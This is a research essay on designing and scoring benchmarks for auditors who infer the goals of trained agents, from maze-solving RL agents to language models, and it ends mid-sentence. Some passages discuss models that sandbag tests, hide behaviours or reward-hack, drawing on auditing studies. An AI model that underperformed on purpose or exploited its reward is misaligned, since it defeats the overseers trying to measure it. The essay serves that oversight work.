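Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, give the example of a dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play in the garden. The dog may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may just have learned that whining gets the door opened. They argue that deliberately training a model to deceive doesn't remove this ambiguity, because the training may have produced only a conditioned reflex. Similarly, a mouse that reliably reaches the cheese could be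 planning a route or following a set of habits that lead there.

The objection is correct about claims of this kind, but an answer key can contain weaker ones. "This network represents cheese as its objective and searches for ways to reach it" is a claim about mechanism, and confirming it in a trained network requires interpretability. A simulator can confirm a claim about behaviour, such as "In mazes of this type, this mouse goes to the cheese and not the gem", and that seems to be enough for most tests of goal auditors.

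### What the weaker claim can support

The most direct evidence of an agent's goal is its behaviour on levels where different goals would lead to different actions. Smith and colleagues recommend testing for deception in the same way, by changing the situation slightly and seeing whether the behaviour changes as the hypothesis predicts. For example, one could check whether the dog gives up when its owner is clearly sceptical, or move the cheese and see where the mouse goes.

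Certifying the mouse's goal from where it goes in the mazes avoids circularity when testing white-box tools, because those tools get their answer from its activations. Agreement between the tool's answer and the answer key is therefore informative. This helps less with black-box auditors, who use the same kind of evidence as the builder. They can still be tested on how few mazes they need, as long as the builder keeps the certification mazes secret.

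Behaviour can only decide between goals that somebody thought of, and there are deeper limits to inferring a reward from it. It may also suggest a different goal from the one suggested by other parts of the trained system. Langosco's CoinRun agents had an actor, which chooses moves, and a critic, which estimates future reward during training. When the researchers made the wall at the end of the level passable, the actor kept going right and walked through it in all 114 cases. The critic gave its highest values just in front of the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no clear difference to them. An auditor could therefore infer from the critic that the goal was to reach the wall, but from the agent's behaviour that it was to go as far right as possible. The second answer is right for an audit of what the agent does, but the answer key should be labelled as describing the actor.

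Testing one agent more thoroughly reveals little about another. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified version of Langosco's maze. They shrank it to 5 by 5 cells and removed the dead ends, which cut each training run from about 40 GPU-hours to 40 GPU-minutes. In one experiment they trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the training mazes. When given a choice between a green line and a yellow gem, many agents chose the line and others chose the gem.

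The likely explanation is that image files store yellow as red plus green, so a mouse can learn to spot a yellow line through either channel. The researchers think that the mice relying on green went to the line and the mice relying on red went to the gem. Langosco's finding that mice prefer colour to shape seems to be largely a result of this encoding. In another batch of 512 mice trained to reach a white line, exactly one combined good navigation with a strong preference for a white gem over a yellow line, so giving all 512 the same goal label would have been wrong for that one.

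Testing a tool on a large family of agents makes errors like this less important. If the tool's answers match measured behaviour across hundreds of mice, one wrong label hardly matters. However, agents trained the same way may share a quirk, and the tool may be detecting that quirk instead of the goal.

Families also reveal how often a one-word answer is inadequate. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained maze agents to reach objects of particular shapes and colours, some of them for one object and then another. They tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 runs per pair, and modelled its choices by giving every object a score s:

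P(agent reaches A before B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)).

Two objects with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen, and a larger gap means a more reliable preference. Scores fitted on three quarters of the data correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. The agents' preferences were coherent but graded, and values from the first stage of training persisted after the second. Shape usually mattered more than colour, the reverse of Langosco's result. An agent trained on a red cross and then a black ring may want both to some degree, so its entry in the key should be a list of scores.

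A test can also ask the auditor to predict what the agent will do in new levels rather than to name its goal. The simulator can score these predictions without anyone having to agree on what a goal is, and predictions about an agent with mixed preferences are no harder to score than any others.

Brown and Young show how well this can work without access to the agent. Their model describes an object by a list of features φ and gives it the value φ · Sw. Here w is a set of ten numbers that change during simulated training, and S is a matrix that sets how strongly each feature affects learning. In the simplest case, training on a goal g changes w only in the direction Sᵀφ_g, until the value of g reaches a fixed level. The effects of earlier training in other directions remain, which explains why old goals persist. With 57 shared settings, the model predicted the preferences of 298 agents fairly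 well, and a version fitted only to agents with one stage of training also worked for agents with two. The study used one type of network and one random seed per agent.

This success makes auditors harder to score, because the model predicted well from an agent's training history without examining the agent. An auditor who knew that history could do the same without doing any auditing. A fair test should hide the history, or count only the improvement over a prediction made from it. An auditor with a copy of the network could also run it in the new level and predict its behavior perfectly without understanding it, so the test has to limit runs or ask about levels that the auditor can't recreate. Even then, good predictions on the tested levels don't guarantee good predictions on levels unlike them.

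### Certifying a cheese-seeking mouse

For a test with cheese, a gem and a corner, the following procedure would produce a usable answer key.

1. Before training, write down the candidate goals, including dull ones such as "the nearest object" and "anything yellow". Set the pass marks at the same time.
2. Train a batch of mice for each intended goal, using several seeds and at least two recipes. For cheese-seekers, place the cheese, the gem and the mouse at random in every level, and reward only the cheese.
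3. Test navigation on new, solvable mazes. In Ramanauskas and Şimşek's small maze, a trained mouse needed about 4 steps to reach an object and a random one about 96, so incompetence was easy to spot.
4. Measure choices on 1,000 new mazes in which the candidate goals lie in different directions. Then make the gem invisible and count how often the mouse steps on it anyway. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found a rate of about 20% for accidents like this, and therefore treated 80% as a full preference. Mazes with well-separated routes allow a stricter pass mark, such as 95%, and with 1,000 mazes the margin of error at that level is about 1.4 percentage points.
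5. Hold one maze fixed and move the cheese to every open cell, to look for blind spots. Then remove it, recolour it and swap its position with the gem's.
6. Record the measured preferences, the type of maze they apply to and the exact version of the weights. "Cheese over gem in 97% of 13-by-13 mazes with both in view" is a better entry than "cheese".
7. Sort the mice that fail. Retrain or discard those that can't navigate. If a mouse competently pursues some other goal, such as the corner, relabel it and repeat steps 4 and 5 on fresh mazes, because the first set suggested the new label. Put mice with mixed or unstable preferences in a separate group and score auditors on predicting their choices.
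8. Publish how many mice fell into each group. Cooney and colleagues left out one model because it wouldn't lie consistently, and said so. A builder who quietly drops every mouse that is hard to label will end up with an easier test, and auditors will look better than they are.

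## What behaviour alone can reveal about a goal

A black-box auditor watches the mouse much as the builder did when certifying it, but doesn't know which goal the builder intended. Inverse reinforcement learning, the formal study of this problem, looks for a reward that would explain the observed behaviour.

### Why many rewards fit the same actions

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell proved the basic result in 2000. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate it for an observer who knows the rules of the environment and what the agent would do in every state. Let R list the reward for each state, and let γ, a number between 0 and 1, be the discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. P_π is the matrix of probabilities of moving from one state to another under the agent's policy π, and P_a is the same matrix for an agent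 that always takes action a. The policy is optimal exactly when

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a.

The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R gives the long-run value of each state to an agent that keeps following π. The inequality therefore requires the agent's chosen action to lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as those any other action would lead to. This rules out many rewards but leaves a whole region of them.

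That region always includes a reward of zero everywhere, because every action is optimal when none of them earns anything. It also includes rescaled copies of the true reward. Amin and Singh show that R and αR + c have the same optimal policies in every environment, for any positive α and any constant c. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states are equivalent to 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Amin and Singh regard this ambiguity as superficial, like the choice between dollars and cents. However, their proof assumes that the agent collects rewards forever. If the episode ends at the cheese, adding a constant can change behaviour, because a mouse that earns a point for every step has a reason to stay away from the cheese.

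Potential shaping can make a reward more misleading. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, credit the result to a 1999 paper by Ng and colleagues. Choose any function Φ of the state, with Φ = 0 wherever the episode ends, and add

F(s,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over a whole run, these additions cancel until only −Φ(s₀) remains, where s₀ is the starting state. The agent's moves can't change that amount, so the optimal policies stay the same.

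For example, let γ be 0.9, and let Φ be 10 on the gem's square and 0 elsewhere. Stepping onto the gem earns 9 extra points. Stepping off on the next move loses 10 points, which one step of discounting reduces to 9, so the visit earns nothing overall. A mouse with this reward behaves exactly like one that ignores the gem, but anyone reading the list of rewards would see 9 points for touching it.

Skalse and colleagues show that if an observer knows all the optimal actions in every state, the possible rewards are exactly those that make these actions, and no others, optimal. The other actions can be worse by any amount, so the behaviour doesn't show whether the mouse would lose a crumb or the whole cheese by taking a wrong turn.

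An agent that makes mistakes can reveal more. A common model of such an agent is the Boltzmann-rational policy,

π(a | s) ∝ exp(β A(s,a)),

where A(s,a) is the value of action a compared with the best action available, and β measures how reliably the agent chooses better actions. Costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones, so the frequency of each mistake shows how much the agent loses by it. Skalse and colleagues prove that this policy determines the reward except for potential shaping and changes that leave the expected reward for every state and action the same.

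The proof assumes unlimited data and a known β. If a mouse turns towards the cheese 90% of the time, then β multiplied by the difference in value between the two turns is ln 9, or about 2.2. An auditor who doesn't know β can't tell whether the mouse has a strong preference and is clumsy, or has a mild preference and is careful.

### Watching levels and designing them

An auditor who only has to choose between cheese and gem doesn't need the whole reward function. Suppose the two goals are equally likely at first, and the mouse follows its goal with probability 0.9 at any fork where one branch leads to the cheese and the other to the gem. A cheese-seeker takes the cheese branch with probability 0.9 and a gem-seeker takes it with probability 0.1, so each turn towards the cheese multiplies the odds in favour of cheese by 9. Two such turns give odds of 81:1, or a probability of about 98.8%.

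In levels that don't distinguish the goals, the odds stay at 1:1 however many the auditor watches.

Suppose one level in 1,000 distinguishes the goals and the auditor watches 500 random levels. The probability that none of them distinguishes the goals is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.61. The auditor would have to watch about 4,700 random levels for a 95% chance of seeing at least two that do. Designing two such levels would provide the same evidence.

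An auditor needs to be able to design levels. This matters most for goal misgeneralisation, where a proxy goal survives training because few training levels distinguish it from the intended goal. An auditor who samples those same levels is therefore unlikely to detect it. If a test gave auditors only recordings of random levels, their results would depend largely on whether the recordings happened to include a level that distinguishes the two goals.

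Two forks won't always be enough. A cheese-seeker has an 18% chance of turning once in each direction, which returns the odds to 1:1, and a 1% chance of turning towards the gem both times. The calculation also assumes that mistakes at different forks are independent. If a mouse tends to turn left, two forks with the cheese on the left are poor evidence, so the auditor should swap the sides. If the cheese branch also led to the top right corner both times, the odds of cheese against corner haven't changed.

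Amin and Singh studied how much more an observer can learn about an agent's goal by choosing its environments. In one example, an agent always takes the shortest route to a square x. It may value only x, or it may also value a square y that lies on the way. Moving the walls shows that the agent also values y. Another maze shows that the agent prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4 steps away.

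They first consider an observer who can set the transition rules freely. The observer pairs up the states and lets the agent choose between the two in each pair, which halves the number of candidates for the best state in a single experiment. The same procedure finds the worst state. The observer then offers the agent a choice between each remaining state and a gamble between the best and worst, and adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent. The number of experiments grows only with log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the error allowed. For 100 states and an error of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, it takes roughly 20 experiments.

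Someone designing mazes usually has less freedom than this, so Amin and Singh also tested an observer who could only build walls. In each 10-by-10 grid, one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. Their algorithm chose mazes to rule out as many of the remaining candidate rewards as possible. After 25 mazes, its largest error on any square averaged 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two methods that drew mazes at random. With a single maze, the lowest error was more than 5. The random methods seemed to stop improving, perhaps because later mazes mostly repeated what earlier ones had shown.

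These observers saw what the agent would do from every square, and the agent never made a mistake, so real audits will need more data. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) also uses several tasks to reduce the ambiguity and infer a reward that carries over to new tasks.

### Agents that may be irrational

All of these methods assume that the observer knows how the agent turns its goal into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe behaviour as the result of a reward R and a planner p, a function that turns a reward into a policy π, so that p(R) = π. The planner includes the agent's skills, biases and blunders. They prove that for any policy and any reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward. The proof simply uses a planner that outputs π whatever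 reward it receives.

For a mouse that always goes to the cheese, each of these explanations fits perfectly:

- The mouse wants cheese and plans well.
- The mouse wants to avoid cheese and always chooses the worst action for that purpose.
- The mouse wants nothing and follows a fixed rule that leads to the cheese.

Watching more mazes doesn't help, because every explanation can cover all of them.

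Armstrong and Mindermann find that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the planner and the reward. Reversing the sign of the reward and having the planner reverse it back takes very little extra code, so the explanation that the mouse is self-defeating is about as simple as the explanation that it is sensible. The explanation that the mouse wants nothing is close to the shortest possible, because any complete explanation already contains enough information to produce the policy. They also argue, less formally, that a reasonable account of a human's desires and biases would be longer than these degenerate ones. The results depend on using a reasonable programming language, which has no agreed definition.

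They conclude that the observer has to add assumptions about the planner or the reward that can't come from observation. An auditor of trained agents can make some good ones. Training strengthens behaviour that scores well, so it seems unlikely to produce a mouse that systematically defeats its own purposes. The mouse that follows a fixed rule is harder to dismiss, since training strengthens useful habits too. But if the auditor already knows the mouse's whole policy and only has to predict where it will go, all the explanations lead to the same prediction.

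### Predicting the agent somewhere new

An auditor rarely knows an agent's whole policy. Even knowing its goal may not be enough to predict its behaviour in an unfamiliar environment, because the agent also acts on its beliefs. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculate how far past behaviour constrains later choices. They assume that the agent maximises expected utility according to an internal causal model, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of each decision in the training environment.

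In Bellot and colleagues' main example, a medical AI chooses between treatments A and B for a disease that also depends on blood pressure. The AI then has to treat patients who take a second drug that holds their blood pressure at a set level. Bellot and colleagues construct two internal models that agree on every observation from training. In one, A helps 20% of the new patients and B helps 80%; in the other, A helps 80% and B helps 40%. Two AIs that were indistinguishable in training would therefore prescribe different treatments to these patients.

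Bellot and colleagues define the preference gap as the difference in expected utility between two decisions, according to the agent's own model. It ranges from −1 to 1. The training data show that the gap in favour of B is at least −0.4 and the gap in favour of A is at least −0.8. Both lower bounds are negative, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. Data from several environments can tighten the bounds. But if the observer knows only that some part of the environment has changed, and not how, past behaviour doesn't rule anything out.

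The bounds tend to be more informative when the new situation was common in training. If the cheese was always in the corner during training, the probability of finding it elsewhere was zero, so the formula does not limit what the mouse might do when the cheese is somewhere else.

These figures also assume that the AI pursues the outcome recorded in the data. If it has learned a proxy goal, and the observer knows nothing about how the proxy relates to that outcome, its behaviour in the new environment is again unconstrained. But if the observer knows that the proxy is satisfied with probability at least 0.9 whenever the recorded outcome is good, the bounds become −0.64 and −0.82, only somewhat wider than before.

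Skalse and colleagues found a similar problem for inferred rewards. If the reward can depend on the state that an action leads to, a reward that fits one environment perfectly can have any expected value in another wherever the transition probabilities differ. For example, CoinRun levels with a solid end wall provide no evidence about how much an agent would value walking through it. It therefore seems best for a first test of auditors to keep the rules of movement fixed and change only the layout and object positions.

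### Choosing from a list of goals

The task is easier when the observer has a short list of goals and knows that one of them is correct. Researchers call this goal recognition. The observer sees part of an agent's path, or some of its actions, and chooses the goal that explains them best.

*GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) uses demonstrations to learn how agents with each goal behave. In the paper's example, a person has two equally quick routes to a grocery store and nearly always takes the one through a park. If this person sets off in the other direction, a method that assumes only efficient travel would assign about the same probability to the store and the workplace, while one that has learned from earlier walks would assign a higher probability to the workplace.

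GRAIL trains one imitation policy for each candidate goal, then chooses the goal whose policy's actions have the smallest average squared difference from the observed actions. The tests used a 9-by-9 MiniGrid world and the F₁ score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. With six possible goals, optimal agents and 30% of the path visible, the simplest version of GRAIL scored 0.84, compared with 0.57 for an earlier method based on reinforcement learning. With 10% visible, the scores were 0.42 and 0.31. When agents systematically preferred certain routes, GRAIL was nearly perfect and the earlier method scored 0.3 to 0.5.

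The demonstrations provide the information about planning that Armstrong and Mindermann showed was missing. This approach would work well in a testbed with many certified mice, but it requires examples of agents pursuing each candidate goal.

Language models can attempt goal recognition without demonstrations. In *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026) gave four models the rules of a planning problem, a list of candidate goals and some of the agent's actions. The problems included stacking blocks, delivering packages and moving containers with dock robots. The models assigned each goal a likelihood and returned the most likely one, or all of the top goals if there was a tie. An answer counted as correct if it included the true goal.

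The researchers compared the models with a program that uses landmarks, which are actions that every plan for a goal must include. The program chooses the goal for which the observed actions include the largest share of landmarks. The table shows the percentage of correct answers across all four kinds of problem.

| Recogniser | 10% of actions seen | 50% seen | All seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark program | 44.8 | 69.0 | 98.8 |
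| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.3 | 76.7 | 96.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.3 | 45.5 | 78.5 |
| GPT-4o | 44.3 | 36.4 | 44.8 |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3.0 | 6.8 | 24.5 |

GPT-OSS-20B leads at 10% partly because of the scoring rule. It named an average of 4.9 goals per problem, while the landmark program named 1.3. GPT-4o did no better after seeing every action than after seeing a tenth of them, which suggests it relied on which goals seemed plausible in advance. GPT-5.4, OpenAI's most advanced model at the time of the tests, improved with more evidence but had trouble with long plans. On the dock-robot problems, its answers included the true goal only 54% of the time even when it saw the whole plan, compared with 93% for the landmark program. An AI auditor working in a simulator would probably do better if it could run code to calculate what each goal requires.

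### Inferring the objectives of language models

Several groups have applied inverse reinforcement learning to language models. They compare a model's answers before and after training with a reward, then look for a scoring function that prefers the later answers. Because they chose the reward, they can check the inferred scoring function against it.

*Insights from the Inverse* (Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues, 2024) inferred rewards from the outputs of models with 70 million and 410 million parameters, which the researchers had trained to write less toxic text. The inferred rewards classified text as toxic or non-toxic with accuracies of 84% and 89%. Both were slightly more accurate than the reward used in training, so agreement with toxicity labels doesn't establish that the method recovered that reward exactly. The choice of examples can also determine the result. In a small demonstration,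 the researchers contrasted non-toxic outputs from the trained model with toxic outputs from the model before that training. A scoring function that separates those examples will probably measure toxicity, whatever the trained model's goal is.

A single inferred reward also hides the fact that others fit equally well. Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, therefore estimate a probability distribution over rewards. They describe each output o by a list of features φ(o), taken from a fixed language model, and give it the reward θ · φ(o), where θ is an unknown list of weights. For a pair consisting of an output o⁺ from the trained model and an output o⁻ from the earlier one, they set

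P(o⁺ preferred to o⁻ | θ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α θ · [φ(o⁺) − φ(o⁻)])),

where α is a fixed constant. They start with a broad distribution over θ and update it in rounds as more pairs arrive.

Bou and colleagues take a shrinking distribution over the weights as evidence that the ambiguity is decreasing. They measure its size by the log determinant of the covariance matrix, which under their approximation equals the sum of the log variances of all the weights. This sum can fall a long way while one weight remains as uncertain as it was at the start. If that weight separates "avoid toxic statements" from "avoid rude words", the auditor still doesn't know which the model learned. Prompts where these aims conflict, such as a request to explain an insult in a historical letter, would help show which one it learned, as forks in a maze do.

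The framework includes two further checks. The first adds irrelevant keywords to prompts, which should make the inferred reward less certain. If the reward relies on a shortcut, it may become more confident instead. The second uses the inferred reward to retrain the original model. Bou and colleagues report that this reduced toxicity about as much as training on the true reward did. This is good evidence that the inferred reward is useful for training, but two rewards that have similar effects on the tested prompts can still have different effects on other prompts.

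Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, apply a similar approach to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward by exploiting flaws in how the reward measures quality. For each prompt, they mix one answer from the trained model with several from the earlier model, and train a separate network to pick out the trained model's answer. In theory, the network's score for an answer y to a prompt x approaches

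R(x,y) = β log[π_E(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + c(x),

where π_E is the trained model, π₀ is the earlier one, β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the earlier model, and c(x) is an amount that depends only on the prompt. The correlation with the true reward was at least 0.89 in every configuration they tested. When they trained new models on the inferred rewards, these models won between 48% and 52% of comparisons with the originals.

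However, this formula gives a reward for almost any pair of models, whether or not either pursues a goal. That reward restates how the answers changed, much as one of Armstrong and Mindermann's degenerate explanations rewards an agent for doing whatever it does. The high correlation is informative because the researchers already knew that training had optimised a particular reward. If an auditor didn't know this, a close fit wouldn't show that the model had a goal.

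Beigi and colleagues then break the inferred reward into simpler features and look for those that are unusually active in known examples of hacking. They report identifying hacking features with more than 90% precision. The features come from the network they trained to imitate the reward, so the method needs samples from the audited model but no access to its internals. It also needs examples of the hacking in advance, so an auditor who doesn't yet know what the model is doing wrong would first have to find some.

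## Running the audit and scoring the answer

The builder now has a set of mice with measured goals and wants to know whether an auditor can identify those goals. A correct answer is weak evidence that the auditor's method works if the auditor could have reached it by reading a file name, guessing the most common goal or glancing at the mouse's route. A fixed protocol rules out most of these shortcuts.

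### The protocol

1. Freeze the mice and the answers. Before any auditor starts, save the exact weights, the answer key, the marking rules and the planned analysis, and publish a hash of the files (a short code that changes if anyone edits them). A builder who reads a plausible wrong answer may otherwise decide that it was right all along.
2. Keep the auditors blind. Remove file names, reward code and training levels, and don't reveal how many mice have each goal. Whoever marks the answers shouldn't know which tool produced them.
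3. Fix the access and the budget. Specify how many runs the auditor gets, how much computing time, and whether it may design levels, edit activations or retrain the network.
4. Include agents with no hidden goal, so that the test can measure false alarms.
5. Give every tool the same transcript. As in *Pando*, record each agent's behaviour once, give the recording to every auditor, and compute each tool's output on those same runs. This prevents auditors from designing levels, which can be their best source of evidence, so it's worth adding a second round in which each auditor chooses, say, ten levels, with and without the tool.
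6. Hold out levels for scoring, and hold out mice too. The developers of *AuditBench* tuned their tools on 12 of its 56 models, but their reported results include at least some of those 12. A stricter test would leave them out.

With language models, the agent's settings are part of the access conditions. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained a small reasoning model on medical advice and varied how much of it was subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its answers looked like those of a model trained only on correct advice until the harmful share reached 90%. With reasoning switched off, its answers grew steadily worse as the share rose, so two auditors who tested it in different settings could have reached opposite conclusions.

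*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) is a useful example to follow for the fourth step. Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test of ability. The auditing team received two sandbagging models and three benign ones. The benign models had to stay within five percentage points of the originals on every task in the game, and a referee rejected any that showed signs of sandbagging. The red team could still train harmless oddities into them to fool white-box tools. The equivalent in a maze is a mouse that seeks cheese, as its builder says it does, but has an odd habit, such as keeping to the left-hand wall. *AuditBench* has no such controls, because all 56 of its models have a hidden behaviour. An auditor who always reports that a model has one is therefore never wrong about that.

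Kaplan's study suggests two more controls. The first compares two samples from the same model, which should show no difference. In a maze test, the builder could submit one mouse twice under different names and see whether the auditor gives the same answer. The second uses changes of known size. The builder could submit mice that choose the gem at 60%, 75% and 90% of forks to see how weak a preference the auditor can detect.

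### Choosing from a list or describing the goal

The simplest form of answer is a choice from a list, such as cheese, gem, key, dish or corner. Code can mark it, and the expected score from guessing is known. But the auditor learns from the list what to look for, and the true goal may not be on it. The auditor can also exploit a goal that is more common than the others. If 60 of 100 mice want cheese, always answering "cheese" scores 60%. The builder should assign goals at random with equal probability and include "none of these" as an option.

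Asking for probabilities gets more information from each answer. The Brier score is

B = Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²,

where pᵢ is the probability given to goal i, and oᵢ is 1 for the true goal and 0 for the others. Lower is better. With five goals, giving each one 20% scores 0.8. Giving the right goal 60% and the others 10% each scores 0.2, while complete confidence in a wrong goal scores 2. Auditors get the best expected score by reporting what they actually believe, so bluffing doesn't pay.

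An auditor who describes the goal freely can name one that the builder left off the list. The easiest way to game a free description is to be vague. "This mouse heads for a prominent feature of the level" is right whether the goal is the cheese, the gem or the corner. Another way is to guess many times. *AuditBench* counts an audit as successful if any of ten guesses is right. Its auditors don't see the list of 14 behaviours, but anyone who did could pick ten of them at random and succeed 71% of the time.

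Limits on length and on the number of guesses help keep vague or catch-all descriptions from scoring well. The judge can mark each description against the answer keys of other, randomly chosen mice as a further check. If a description matches the wrong mouse 40% of the time, vagueness alone could produce a score of roughly 40%, and the auditor has to beat that. The judge also needs a rule for correct answers that aren't in the key. The *AuditBench* models kept some quirks of the model they came from, so an auditor could find a real problem and still get no credit.

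The judge is often another language model, which can make mistakes. Kaplan argues that when one judge rates a model before and after a change, its biases cancel as long as they stay the same. By the same reasoning, a lenient judge should raise the scores of two tools about equally. This may not hold if one tool leads auditors to write longer or more technical answers that the judge overrates, so people should also score a sample of the answers.

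### Comparing reward functions

An auditor who uses inverse reinforcement learning answers with a whole reward function. Scoring it by its numerical difference from the true one works poorly, because rescaling and potential shaping change the numbers without changing the best behaviour. Two tiny rewards with opposite signs also differ little numerically, but they lead to opposite behaviour.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a distance called EPIC that gets round this. It first replaces each reward R with a standard version,

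C(R)(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + E[γR(s′,A,S′) − R(s,A,S′) − γR(S,A,S′)],

where S, S′ and A are states and actions drawn at random. The added terms remove any shaping. Suppose shaping adds 9 points for stepping onto the gem, as in the earlier example. The term γR(s′,A,S′) looks one move ahead and subtracts the equal loss for stepping off. The other terms cancel what is left.

EPIC then takes a set of moves and calculates the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for opposites. In a 3-by-3 grid, Gleave and colleagues compared two rewards that lead to the same best route when every move succeeds, but to different routes when the agent sometimes slips towards a cliff. The distance between these rewards was 0.27. If the agents never slipped, watching them would have suggested that the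 two rewards were the same.

The result depends on which moves go into the correlation. Gleave and colleagues designed a reward called Mirage to exploit this. It matches the true reward everywhere except near one rarely visited spot, where it gives a higher reward than the real goal does. On moves from a randomly acting agent, Mirage was 0.017 from the true reward, closer than a well-learned reward at 0.036. But agents trained on Mirage scored about −30 under the true reward, compared with about −5 for agents trained on the learned one. Adding an expert agent's moves to the random ones raised Mirage's distance to 0.397. The builder should therefore include a broad range of plausible moves and keep the selection secret.

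EPIC also pairs start and end states at random, so it evaluates rewards on impossible moves, such as jumping across the maze. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that a learned reward may be inaccurate for such moves because its training data didn't include them.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, developed a family of distances that take the environment's rules of movement into account. One version standardises a reward by calculating

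c(R)(s,a,s′) = E[R(s,a,S′) − V^π(s) + γV^π(S′)],

where S′ is now a state that the action can really lead to, and V^π(s) is the expected total reward from state s under some fixed policy π. This removes shaping, and also any differences that average out over the possible results of an action. Dividing by the overall size of the result removes scale, and an ordinary distance completes the calculation.

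A STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. It also limits how much harm a wrong answer can do. Let J₁(π) be the expected total reward of policy π under the true reward R₁. If the auditor's reward R₂ ranks π₂ at least as high as π₁, then

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁,R₂)

for some constant U. There is a matching lower bound on the worst case, so a large distance means that some choice guided by R₂ would be costly. Skalse and colleagues prove that EPIC doesn't guarantee the upper bound. On 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the correlation with actual regret was 0.856 for a STARC distance and 0.778 for EPIC.

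STARC seems the better choice for a test that keeps the rules of movement fixed, and EPIC for one that changes them. Both are less precise when the builder has to estimate them from samples. In a simulated robot arm, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90 between two equivalent rewards, although the true distance was 0. Their estimates were 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the exact opposite, so the order was still right. An auditor's score is easier to interpret next to reference points like these.

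A learned reward can also fit every ordinary level for the wrong reason. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, trained a network to predict the reward in a grid where an agent earns 1 for covering a goal block. The network learned to output 1 whenever no goal block was visible, which works because the agent hides the block by standing on it. When the researchers removed the block, the network still output nearly 1. Yet agents trained on this faulty reward did almost as well as others, even in levels with two goals. The learned reward would fail badly in a level with an object that erased the goal blocks.

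The biggest difficulty is finding a true reward to compare with. Jenner and Gleave (2022) observe in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* that people mostly need to learn rewards when no true one is available. A simulator stores the training reward, but that is the wrong reference for a mouse that learned a proxy goal. This form of answer therefore works best for agents that calculate their moves directly from a known reward. For trained mice, the builder could compare the auditor's reward with preference scores fitted to the mouse's measured choices, but those scores cover only the objects in the test.

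### Predicting what the agent will do

Asking for predictions avoids disputes about what a goal is, but most moves are easy to predict even without knowing the goal. Suppose a mouse's route has 20 moves and only 2 depend on its goal. An auditor who knows only that mice take short routes will get the other 18 right and one of the 2 by luck, for a score of 95%. The score should therefore count only the moves where the candidate goals lead to different choices.

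The builder can collect the report and end the auditor's access before releasing the new levels, so that the auditor can't run the network in them. A separate reader can then make the predictions from the report alone. *Pando* does this with two language models, one to infer a rule and one to apply it. Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024), in *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, used a neural network as the reader. The network learned from pairs of short runs and the rewards they earned, then predicted the rewards of new runs. The explanations brought its predictions closer to the real rewards, but the predictions remained imperfect.

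This method tests whether another person or program can use the report to make predictions. The report needs a length limit, because an auditor could otherwise submit a table of moves or a program that imitates the mouse. The reader should also make predictions without the report, to show how much it could have guessed.

For a first test with cheese, a gem and a corner, it seems best to have the auditor assign probabilities to a list of goals and predict what the agent will do at held-out forks, since code can score both. A short free-form description is still worth collecting in case the auditor notices a goal that isn't on the list.

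### How many agents the test needs

With five equally common candidates, guessing is right 20% of the time. Suppose an auditor with a new tool is right about 30 of 50 mice, or 60%. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for the auditor's true success rate:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the observed rate, n is the number of mice and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Here it runs from about 46% to 72%. The auditor is clearly better than chance. But if the same auditor scores 50% without the tool, the result doesn't show that the tool helped, especially as 25 right out of 50 has its own interval of 37% to 63%.

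Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals for small tests because the more common formula, based on the central limit theorem, tends to give intervals that are too narrow. If an auditor gets 10 out of 10, that formula gives an interval from 100% to 100%, while the Wilson interval runs from 72% to 100%.

Testing both versions of the auditor on the same mice makes the comparison more precise, because some mice are hard for everyone. An AI auditor can do this if it starts each audit with no memory of the last. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of cases needed. With one answer per mouse from each version, it becomes

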